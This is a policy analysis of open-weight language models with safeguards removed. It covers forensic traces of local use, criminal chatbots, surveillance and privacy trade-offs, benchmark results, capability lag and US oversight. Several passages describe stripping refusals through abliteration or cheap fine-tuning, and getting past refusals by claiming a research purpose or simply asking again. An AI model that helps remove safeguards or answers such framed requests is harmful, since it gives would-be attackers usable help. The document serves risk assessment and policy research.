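*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* warns that open-weight models enable "unique forms of unmonitorable misuse". This is accurate for outside monitoring of a disconnected computer. A model file in the usual formats holds weights and settings, but no program that could report how someone uses it. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a policy paper published on uncensorable.ai, goes further and describes local use as having "no logging". The developer receives no logs, but several popular programs for running models keep detailed records on the user's own machine.

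In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested what an examiner could recover from three of these programs: LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp. LM Studio is a desktop application that looks similar to an ordinary chatbot. Users can control Ollama with typed commands, or other software can use it to run models. Both rely on llama.cpp, which people can also run directly. Murtuza installed each program on clean Windows and Linux machines, entered the same ten prompts, shut the machines down normally and searched copies of the disks.

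| Program | Prompts recovered from the disk | Answers recovered from the disk |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | All ten | All ten, with times and the model's name |
| Ollama, typed commands | All ten | None in the prompt history |
| Ollama, through other software | None in the prompt history | None in the prompt history |
| llama.cpp, prompt included in the command that starts it | All on Linux; the commands also survived on Windows | Not reported |
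| llama.cpp, prompts typed during a session | None | Not reported |

Prompts typed during a llama.cpp session may be recoverable only from the computer's working memory, which loses its contents when the machine shuts down. Police who seize a computer that is switched off could find the model but no record of any conversation.

An examiner can also identify the model from the disk. Ollama stores a list of the SHA-256 hashes of each model's parts, which the examiner can compare with those of known files. LM Studio keeps the names of the publisher and repository in its folder structure, so renaming the model file doesn't hide where it came from. LM Studio may also keep text from documents that the user gave the model, even after the user has deleted the originals. In a case about stolen trade secrets, that text could matter more than the conversation.

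These are good results for investigators, but Murtuza obtained them under favourable conditions. The machines were new, the examiner knew which programs to look for, and Murtuza assumed full access to disk and memory and no sophisticated concealment. On a shared computer, police would need other evidence of who was typing. They would also first have to know which computer to search.

### Where use remains visible

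People who don't run a model themselves leave evidence with the companies and individuals who run it for them. Inference providers such as Venice.ai receive every prompt and usually have some record of payment. Venice offers 144 models, according to 10a Labs. One is a version of GLM 4.7 Flash altered with Heretic. Others are closed models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Venice doesn't have Claude's weights, so it must pass requests for Claude to Anthropic or one of Anthropic's partners.

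A routing service, which forwards requests in this way, knows who its customer is, but the company that runs the model may see only a request from the router. An investigator who starts from a suspicious prompt may therefore need records from both. The Strategist's *Uncensored AI models pose an urgent risk to global security* (2025), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reported that some services advertise that they accept cryptocurrency and keep no logs. A warrant can't recover prompts that a company never stored, although payment or connection records may remain.

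Public application code is evidence of what people intend to do with altered models. In the survey of GitHub projects described in the previous section, 10a Labs learned more about use from the code and its instructions than from the models' own pages. One GitHub user had published a hacking assistant and a malware generator, both built on the same Dolphin model, with names and instructions that made their purpose clear. The hacking assistant had 201 stars and the malware generator 25, but stars are bookmarks, and people may bookmark a tool without ever running it.

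Another 110 projects mention Telegram, mostly because they are meant to run bots there. A bot's operator receives each message and Telegram carries it, so either may have records that a court could order it to produce. But an investigator would first have to find a bot that is running and talk to it.

### Documented cases of use

The clearest evidence that criminals use modified open-weight models concerns images. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update published that November, states that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This doesn't show how often people use modified language models to plan serious crimes. An illegal image is itself evidence and may be discovered when someone shares it, but a person can read a model's advice and leave nothing for others to find.

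DIG AI is a chatbot for criminals that runs on Tor, a network designed to hide where its users and websites are. The security company Resecurity says it identified the service on 29 September 2025 and saw use rise over the following months. Resecurity reports in Help Net Security's *DIG AI* that visitors need no account and that the chatbot answered test requests on explosives, drugs and fraud. Its operator, who uses the name Pitch, promoted it on a criminal marketplace, and banners for it appeared on others that sold drugs and stolen payment data.

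If Resecurity's account is accurate, someone built a service without effective refusals and marketed it to criminals. But Resecurity sells protection against such threats, and in its article it doesn't report how many people used the service or trace any particular attack to it. It also doesn't show that DIG AI uses an open-weight model. Pitch claimed that the service was based on "ChatGPT Turbo", which sounds like one of OpenAI's closed models. The claim could be false, but if it is true, DIG AI is a case of someone getting around a closed model's safeguards.

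*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* opens its argument about biological weapons with a suspected laboratory in a Las Vegas house that police and the FBI searched in January 2026. The paper doesn't claim that AI played a part in the suspected laboratory. It cites the house to show that dangerous materials are already in circulation, and argues separately that AI could supply the expertise to use them.

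The public record contains no evidence that anyone at the house used an AI model. KTNV, a Las Vegas television station that obtained the court records, reported that the investigation began when a house cleaner contacted the FBI. She described a foul smell from the garage and said that she and a colleague had fallen ill after going inside. Nevada prosecutors charged the property manager with improper disposal of hydrochloric acid. Federal prosecutors charged him with having guns that his visa barred him from owning, but KTNV later reported that a court had dismissed that charge.

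The FBI recovered 1,266 samples in the search. *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a briefing by Nevada's counter-terrorism centre, SNCTC, says laboratories had tested 15 items by then and lists influenza A and B as the result. Police linked the house to Jia Bei Zhu, who had run a similar site in California. In May 2026 a jury convicted him of selling fraudulent COVID-19 tests and lying to a regulator. Federal agencies concluded that the pathogens at his Fresno site came from a failed attempt to make the tests and had posed no risk to humans, according to *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California.

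The case better illustrates how investigators find a suspected laboratory. They learned of this one because someone reported a smell, and the tip would have reached the FBI whether or not anyone in the house had consulted a model.

### Download records, device scans and privacy

To find users without waiting for a tip, authorities could require hosts to record and report everyone who downloads an altered model. They could also require personal computers to run software that searches for such files. Civil-liberties groups have long opposed searching a whole population to find a suspect, and a recent US case gave them a partial victory.

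In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, and witnesses and security footage indicated that he had been on a mobile phone. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to identify the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held that obtaining such location data is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. The ruling means police need a valid warrant, but the law firm Paul Weiss notes that the justices left lower courts to decide whether this kind of warrant is specific enough to be valid.

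A demand for the name of everyone who downloaded a file works much like a geofence warrant. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* contrasts geofence warrants with traditional ones, in which police identify a suspect before asking a court for permission to search. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls geofence warrants "dragnet surveillance" in *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data* (2026). It was writing about phones, and *Chatrie* doesn't settle whether download records deserve the same protection, because they show what people obtained rather than where they went. But the objection to collecting records on people whom nobody suspects applies to both kinds of records.

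In *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), EPIC objects that Section 702 surveillance, which targets foreigners, also captured Americans' communications. An agency that collected a foreign user's exchanges with a hosted model could pick up material about Americans in the same way.

Device scans would intrude further because they would examine private computers. A scan for known hashes would miss any copy that someone had recompressed. A scan that also looked at conversations would reach material that Murtuza describes as potentially more revealing than a diary. People ask models about their health, money and families, often believing that nobody else will see the questions. Murtuza argues that even when police have a warrant for one computer, examiners should strictly limit their search to the crime named in the warrant.

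Opponents of mass records can argue that police would still have targeted warrants. If police have evidence against someone, a judge can already authorise a search of that person's computer, and the results from LM Studio suggest that they may find whole conversations. But police need grounds for suspicion first, and a person who downloads a model and plans alone may not give them any until late in the planning.

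Hugging Face's logs record the address, time and file name of a download but not its purpose, so they would not distinguish a safety researcher from a man planning a poisoning if both downloaded the same altered model. If 10,000 people downloaded the model and one of them is planning a crime, police with a list of all of them would have to rule out 9,999. Some researchers would avoid the model to stay off the list, and the plotter could get a copy from a friend.

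A device scan would find the modified model on both a researcher's computer and a plotter's, and the researcher's might look worse. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests requires making such requests, and Sokhansanj's tests of altered models used 1,000. The plotter might have asked only three questions about one poison, so an officer who read only the prompts could easily mistake the researcher for the plotter.

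The plotter and the researcher differ in what they do away from the model. If the plotter orders a toxic chemical and the supplier reports it, police can seek a warrant for his computer without learning the researcher's name. His prompts could help prove what he intended. Police could also ask Hugging Face whether his account or address had downloaded the model, a much narrower request than a demand for the full list of downloaders. Hugging Face could answer only if it had kept its logs, which would include the researcher's download too. To guarantee an answer, a government would have to require hosts to keep everyone's records for months or years, with the risk that someone steals them or a later government searches them for another purpose.

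## How much risk de-restricted models add

A government would find it easier to justify keeping everyone's download records if altered models made serious crimes much more likely. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond what closed models, search engines and existing tools already allow. An altered model adds almost no risk when it tells a man which garden plants are poisonous, because he could have found the answer in a library. It adds a great deal if he uses it for three weeks to correct his mistakes in a procedure he would otherwise have abandoned.

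NTIA's 2024 report *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* assesses open models by their marginal risks and benefits but calls both extremely difficult to quantify. Marginal risk also depends on what a model is compared with. A copy of Llama with its safeguards removed adds a lot of risk compared with the official version, which refuses most dangerous requests, but very little compared with the similar copies already online.

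The argument that de-restricted models threaten public safety has five premises:

1. People can remove the safeguards.
2. The model underneath is capable enough to give dangerous help.
3. Users could not easily get the same help elsewhere.
4. Some users would act on it.
5. Nobody can undo the release.

If any of the first four is false, altered models should cause little extra harm. The last determines whether anyone could correct a mistake afterwards.

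### How easily the safeguards come off

The evidence is strongest on the removal of safeguards, which tools such as Heretic have made quick. Abliterated copies now appear online in under three days on average, down from more than 24 days in 2024, according to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, which summarises reporting by WIRED.

Attempts to build sturdier safeguards have had limited success. One approach, unlearning, tries to make a model resistant to harmful changes by suppressing what it knows about dangerous subjects. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research that reversed unlearning by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples. It reports better results from keeping harmful topics out of the training data, since removing a model's refusals can't reveal something it never learned.

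Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, acknowledges that abliteration is uncertain to work on the largest models and can make them perform worse. He cites a successful abliteration of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, but says nobody has publicly shown whether the newest models resist it. He also writes that he knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has published an attempt to strip its safeguards, but OpenAI published one for gpt-oss in 2025.

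Abliteration can also change decisions unrelated to refusals. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), Fafuła found that abliterated versions of Gemma and Qwen made more optimistic stock predictions than the originals. Test results for an original model may therefore not hold for its abliterated copy.

### What the Tech Against Terrorism tests measured

Tech Against Terrorism, the non-profit that counted altered models on Hugging Face, has also tested how readily models help someone who is planning an attack. In a pilot published in July 2026, it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Two of the models were altered copies that other people had made and published. According to Hadley, the organisation's executive director, the team asked each question once, without following up or trying to jailbreak the model. In some requests the team said it wanted to cause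 harm, in some it gave no purpose, and in others it said the request was for research.

The models refused 57% of requests outright and answered another 15% after warning the user. The team judged that around a third of responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. Presenting the same request as research raised the share that models answered from 17% to 42%. The two altered models answered 89% and 100% of requests.

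Hadley calls all these figures lower bounds, because real users can rephrase a question or keep pressing. That is reasonable for how often models comply, but the figures could still overstate how much the models help, since an answer that satisfies a grader could fail in practice. The pilot was also narrow. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), it used only English and covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list.

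The full results followed in October 2026. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reported that Tech Against Terrorism tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them. The team sent each model 627 requests. According to ENTER.CO, it asked more than 200 questions in three ways, posing as a self-declared terrorist, someone running a covert operation and a safety researcher.

Each model received a score out of 100 for how consistently it refused, with more weight on the most dangerous subjects. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Of the 134 models, 81 failed. Another 51 did not fail but still gave useful advice, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). Two models, both from Anthropic, passed provisionally.

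Under this strict rule, a model could refuse 626 requests, answer one and still fail, so the finding that three in five models failed doesn't mean that most models usually help terrorists. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable response in just under 2% of cases, compared with 16.9% for those who said they were safety researchers. The pilot's figure for research requests was 42%, but it came from different questions and a different set of models, so the drop doesn't show that models have improved.

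All 13 abliterated models failed, answering between 87% and 92% of the requests, according to *Колко лесно могат да бъдат заобиколени защитите на изкуствения интелект срещу тероризъм?*, a report by the Bulgarian broadcaster БНТ Новини. The original Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, scored 97, while an abliterated copy scored about 3. When researchers asked how to set up a fake charity for a terrorist organisation, the original refused and the altered copy offered 20 tactics, CBS News reported.

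These scores measure how readily a model answers harmful requests. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism's report cautions that the benchmark doesn't test whether anyone could use the answers. A small model that listed twenty tactics would score about 3 even if the tactics were obvious or wrong. The fall from 97 is strong evidence that abliteration removed Llama's refusals, but it doesn't show how dangerous the answers were.

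Hadley describes models' willingness to help terrorists as almost entirely unmeasured, which overlooks some work by developers. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both include extremism in tests of recent models, though neither company defines the term in its documents on those tests. Tech Against Terrorism also has an interest in showing that such tests are needed, because it wants governments and developers to fund independent benchmarks. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face objects to some of its recommendations but welcomed the benchmark as one signal among many.

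### What the models underneath can do

A model whose safeguards have been removed can't give better help than its weights allow. In hacking, the best open-weight models can already do serious damage. Firefox's developers may publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update, and an attacker who studies the fix can work out the flaw. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its collection of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases and produced working attacks. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

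Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It is less clear how much the models help someone at a laboratory bench, so they ran a randomised trial to find out whether novices do better at physical work with a model's help. Such a trial assigns the language model at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average, and a clear difference in their results is probably due to the model.

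Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were very small or short. Hong and colleagues registered their plans in advance, had independent assessors judge the results and fixed their statistical analysis before learning who was in which group. They found no statistically significant difference on their main measure between novices who used language models and those who did not.

This trial is the best public evidence against the claim that a chatbot can turn a beginner into a capable biologist, but it doesn't prove that models make no difference. If few people in either group can finish a task, a trial may need many participants to detect a modest improvement. The trial also didn't test people with scientific training, who might be better at noticing when a model is wrong.

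The models in the trial also date from mid-2025. CAISI, the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. Anyone can therefore download a model that is probably more capable than the ones the novices used. Nobody can tell from benchmark scores alone whether repeating the trial with current models would produce the same result.

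### Whether the same help is available elsewhere

People have long been able to find dangerous information on the internet, so Tech Against Terrorism tested whether models offer more. It ran automated web searches for its pilot questions, collected what a competent person could have found in a comparable time and compared that with the models' answers. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what the searches found. Hadley says nine of those models gave technically accurate instructions that someone could use. One such answer was enough for a model to be counted, so these figures don't show how often a user would get one.

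De-restricted models need to be compared with closed chatbots as well as search engines, because closed chatbots also help people who ask about violence. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported on tests by the campaign group CCDH in which most of the chatbots gave guidance on weapons, tactics and targets. ChatGPT gave maps of a high school to users who had shown an interest in school violence. In Tech Against Terrorism's October results, falsely claiming to be a safety researcher got a usable response about one time in six. Hadley also cites an experiment in which researchers removed a commercial model's safety behaviour on its developer's own servers, using ten training examples and a few dollars' worth of the developer's fine-tuning service.

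If an attacker can get an answer from a closed chatbot by lying, an altered model may give them no new information. But it is more reliable, because the attacker will rarely have to rephrase a request, and more private if they run it at home, where no developer can ban or report them.

Hadley also thinks the debate concentrates too much on whether a model reveals one decisive secret. He argues that, over a long conversation, a model could settle the doubts of someone who radicalises alone, correct their small errors and encourage them by treating their plan as serious. This is plausible, but the pilot consisted of single questions, so it provides no evidence either way.

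Removing a model's safeguards may add little hacking risk because the official versions already help with hacking. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's counterpart to CAISI, tested Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI in July 2026, the model assisted with attacks "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards also allow it to help develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, UK AISI got past the refusal by asking again.

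For a model like Kimi K3, most of the marginal risk in hacking comes from the developer's release rather than from later changes, so a rule that covered only altered copies would miss that risk. Abliteration makes a much larger difference for a model like Llama 3.1 8B, which refused nearly all of the terrorism requests beforehand.

### Whether anyone would act on it

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of real plots and attacks in which people got practical help from AI. By July 2026 it contained more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) describes one of them, the car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. According to Tech Against Terrorism, a member of the group linked to the attack had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives.

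ChatGPT is a closed chatbot, so the Red Fort case is not evidence about de-restricted models. If anything, it supports the objection that attackers can get help without such models. Attributing the deaths to AI would also require evidence that the plot would have failed or done less damage without the chatbot's answers.

Tech Against Terrorism found only one case that directly involved an altered language model. A self-described National Socialist sold access to an extremist chatbot, built on a model without guardrails, for $14.88, a price that refers to neo-Nazi number codes. LBC reported that the chatbot answered questions about explosives and biological toxins. Apart from this chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism said it had found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it examined. LBC went further than these findings when it claimed in its headline that extremists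 strip safety controls from chatbots "to help plan terror attacks".

The absence of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because offline use is hard to detect and, as Hadley notes, prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier. But the difficulty of finding evidence doesn't show that such use is happening. Some makers of child sexual abuse material use altered image generators, which shows that some criminals will adopt an altered model when it gives them what they want, but not that a language model gives a would-be bomber enough help to matter.

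Sceptics argue that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible and easy to use. Hadley agrees but sees this as a reason for concern, arguing that an abliterated model on private hardware meets all three criteria and that no company can monitor it or cut off access. His argument is stronger for small models than for the most capable ones. Tech Against Terrorism ran an abliterated version of an Alibaba model on a laptop and found that it would answer requests about toxins and explosives. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is far too large for a home computer. An attacker who wanted a model that powerful would normally have to rent servers or use a hosted service, losing some of the privacy that makes an altered model attractive.

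### What permanence adds

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore describes the open release of a model with dangerous capabilities as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The copies will almost certainly persist, but the risk from them may change.

The risk that a de-restricted model adds in hacking may fall over time. An attack on an old Firefox release stops working once users install the update, and defenders can use newer models to find flaws first. The old model still has some value to attackers, who could give it the details of a new flaw. Instructions for making a poison don't become outdated in the same way, so the permanent availability of these models is a greater concern in chemistry and biology.

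Permanence also matters most for the first open release at a given level of capability, because nobody can reverse the decision to make that capability available. If one developer publishes a model in March and another publishes an equally capable one in May, the May release adds little risk because anyone who wants to misuse such a model can already download the March one. Withdrawing the May model would achieve little for the same reason.

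This reasoning can mislead a government if it always compares a new model with the latest one available. If each of ten successive models were slightly more capable than the one before, each would appear to add little risk, although the tenth could be far more dangerous than the first. Comparing every release with what was available on a fixed date would reveal the accumulated change.

### How far open models trail closed ones

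Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. During that time, the closed model's developer can still monitor users and restrict access. UK AISI describes the lag in hacking capabilities as preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

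To measure the lag, researchers give open and closed models the same tests. They find the earlier closed model whose results the open model matches, then count the months between the two releases. In July 2026, UK AISI published its results for GLM-5.2, which came out in June. On 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February, so the lag on these tasks was four months.

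UK AISI also runs longer simulated attacks. One has 32 steps across a company network of about 20 computers, and the institute estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier, in November 2025. UK AISI considers the result weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests. The simulated networks also have nobody defending them, so success on one doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

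Estimates of general ability are similar. In 2024 one group told NTIA that open models were around a year and a half behind. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks in one index, put the lag at about three months in October 2025. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

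A newer measurement suggests a longer lag in hacking. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months on its index of cyber capabilities. GLM-5.3 was the best open model on the index. Epoch AI and UK AISI use different tests, so the longer lag doesn't necessarily mean that open models have fallen further behind since July.

| Measurement | Published | What it covers | Lag |
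|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

Open models may be further behind than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. One possible reason is that developers can prepare their models for public tests. But according to the analysis, some private testers ran open models through outside companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. That would make the gap look larger than it is.

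### Warning time after GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, in September 2026. It is the first model the company has rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level on its own scale of dangerous capabilities. If open-weight models trail Astra by the four to seven months that UK AISI measured, one would match it between January and April 2027. Epoch AI's newer figure of six to seven months would narrow that to March or April.

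These dates illustrate how a government could use a measured lag, but they are not a forecast. UK AISI measured how long open models took to match closed ones released up to February 2026. In April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. UK AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps, and Astra came later than both closed models.

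If the lag of four to seven months held for the April models, an open-weight model would have matched them between August and November 2026. The evidence so far is unclear. In the joint test in July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Counting back six to seven months from Epoch AI's October result would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of March or April. But GLM-5.3 was already in use in September, and counting from then would put it before the jump.

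The calculation also assumes that some developer will have such a model and choose to publish it. A company could keep its most capable weights private, as OpenAI has with Astra. Critical is OpenAI's judgement of its own model, not a score on the tests that UK AISI and Epoch AI used to measure the lag, so an open-weight model could equal Astra on one of those tests without meeting OpenAI's criteria.

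If a comparable open-weight model appears, someone could remove its safeguards within days. It will probably take longer before an attacker can run a model that capable at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year or less. At that pace, a model that matches Astra would run on consumer cards by September 2027 at the latest. An attacker willing to rent servers or pay an inference provider would not have to wait for a smaller model.

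## What governments monitor today

Governments benefit from the months between a closed model's release and that of an open-weight equivalent only if officials measure that gap and prepare for it to close. In July 2024 NTIA recommended that the US government do both and leave open-weight models unrestricted for the time being. American, British and European officials now test or supervise many of the most capable models, but they mostly examine the version that a developer releases, and nobody has the regular job of tracking the altered copies that other people make from it.

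### NTIA's plan

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) drew on 332 public comments. The agency considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, or accepting or promoting them. It chose monitoring because the evidence was not sufficient to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It also argued that a ban would prevent researchers and regulators from learning more about the risks.

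NTIA acknowledged that waiting for evidence has a weakness, because proof that a capability is dangerous may appear only after someone has built or released a model that has it, and nobody can recall published weights. NTIA therefore wanted officials to test closed models that were ahead of the best open ones, to learn what open models could probably do later.

Under the plan, the government would collect evidence by encouraging audits of leading models, or requiring them where it had the authority, and by paying for research into how people use models after release. It would also keep a list of specific risks, each with one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as whether an AI system can act on the world outside its own software, or social, such as how many people use it.

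To evaluate the evidence, officials would compare the indicators with their thresholds and track the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the capability lag. NTIA warned them not to judge models by size alone. The 2023 executive order that prompted the report defined risky models partly as those with tens of billions of parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B is smaller than that but beat the larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks.

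If the evaluation found that a class of models' added risks substantially outweighed their added benefits, the government could restrict access to them. The mildest restriction would let the public use a model on its developer's servers but not download it. NTIA considered even this a heavy burden that should require significant evidence, and pointed out that many risks are easier to reduce in other ways, such as by controlling dangerous materials.

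### The monitoring template

NTIA illustrated the plan with an example about weapons. Evaluators would ask how much training a person needs to make a particular weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. Each pair of answers corresponds to a cell in a grid, and the cell lists measures an agency might consider. In the grid below, "models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting the ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means security checks on customers who retrain closed models through a developer's service.

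| Source of the materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
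| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

Under NTIA's grid, the agency would consider restricting either models or materials if a model let someone with a relevant master's degree make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions. If the law already tightly controlled the materials, the same model would call for no action. But if a later model could guide an average adult through the work, the grid would point to restricting models even with those controls in place.

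NTIA offered this to illustrate the reasoning and left specialists to set the actual thresholds. Placing a model in the correct column would be difficult because, as the randomised trial of novices suggests, high scores on written tests may not carry over to laboratory work. An evaluator who relied on written tests could put a model in the "average adult" column when it belonged further right.

An evaluator who tests only the official version of an open-weight model could underestimate its danger. The model might refuse every question about weapons until someone removes the refusals. The definition that NTIA used includes models that people could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks, even if the developer supplies them with safeguards. An evaluator who followed it would test a copy with the refusals removed.

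### What US officials carried out

President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The NTIA report that the order had commissioned remained as advice, and officials have still done some of what it recommended.

Governments have gone furthest in testing what models can do. NTIA expected the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models before and after release, and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the government access for these tests. The institute became CAISI in 2025 and signed further agreements with developers of closed models in May 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 agreements didn't require the government to make its tests public and didn't include every leading company.

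The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept NTIA's preference for openness. It left the choice between open and closed release to the developer, and it assigned CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national-security risks, including models from rival countries. Since then, CAISI's published work on open-weight models has focused on Chinese ones. In September 2025 it reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. In 2026 it tested GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, Kimi K3.

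CAISI can test models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI without an agreement with either company, because it can download the weights like anyone else. But it can start only after the weights are released, so its tests are more useful for preparing defences or warning American companies against using a model than for deciding whether a developer should release it.

The tests also give officials some idea of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with the older GPT-5.2 is the kind NTIA had asked for.

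The government has done less about the other recommendations. It has not published a list of risks from open-weight models with indicators, thresholds and planned responses, so outsiders can't tell what result would lead it to act. It has not made audits compulsory. Officials may have classified thresholds for some risks, and an order that Trump signed in June 2026 requires one for hacking. But the review under that order is voluntary and reportedly excludes open-weight models.

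NTIA said in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks of open-weight models or respond to them. The government's tests of Chinese models show that it now has some of this capacity. But these tests cover the capabilities of a few prominent models, and there is no sign that the government regularly studies how people alter or use them.

### The order of June 2026

The main official text on how the US government reviews advanced models is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

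The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get early access so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before the model spreads.

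None of this is compulsory. The order bars the use of its review provisions to require a licence or any other government permission to publish a model. Just Security, a legal-analysis site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway, because the order relies on no statute that would authorise it and Congress had not passed one.

The order doesn't mention open weights. A model qualifies based on its hacking ability, so a capable enough open-weight model could meet the official test. The order also doesn't name CAISI, whose parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has only a consulting role in the review. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lead the work.

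The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This part may matter more for altered models, although it applies equally whether the hacker used a closed chatbot, an official open-weight model or a copy with its safeguards removed. Prosecutors can act on it only after someone has committed a crime that investigators can detect.

### What the press reported about the framework

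A White House official confirmed in early August, without giving details, that the administration had finished the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August officials presented it to AI companies in a closed meeting. Forlini (2026) reported the same day in *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Almost everything else outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the meeting or heard about it.

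The White House's AI vetting framework limits review to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national-security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Three people also told Politico that open models are exempt, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the exemption includes Chinese open-weight models.

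If these reports are right, the exemption comes from the framework, not the order. The administration could then remove the exemption without a new presidential order, and the public might not find out because the framework is unpublished.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that companies would submit a version of a model as close to launch as possible, and that officials from different parts of the administration would review it. Axios reported that the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs, and that employee access would be limited during the review. These precautions make sense for a model whose weights will stay private, but if anyone could download the model a month later, they would protect the public only until its release.

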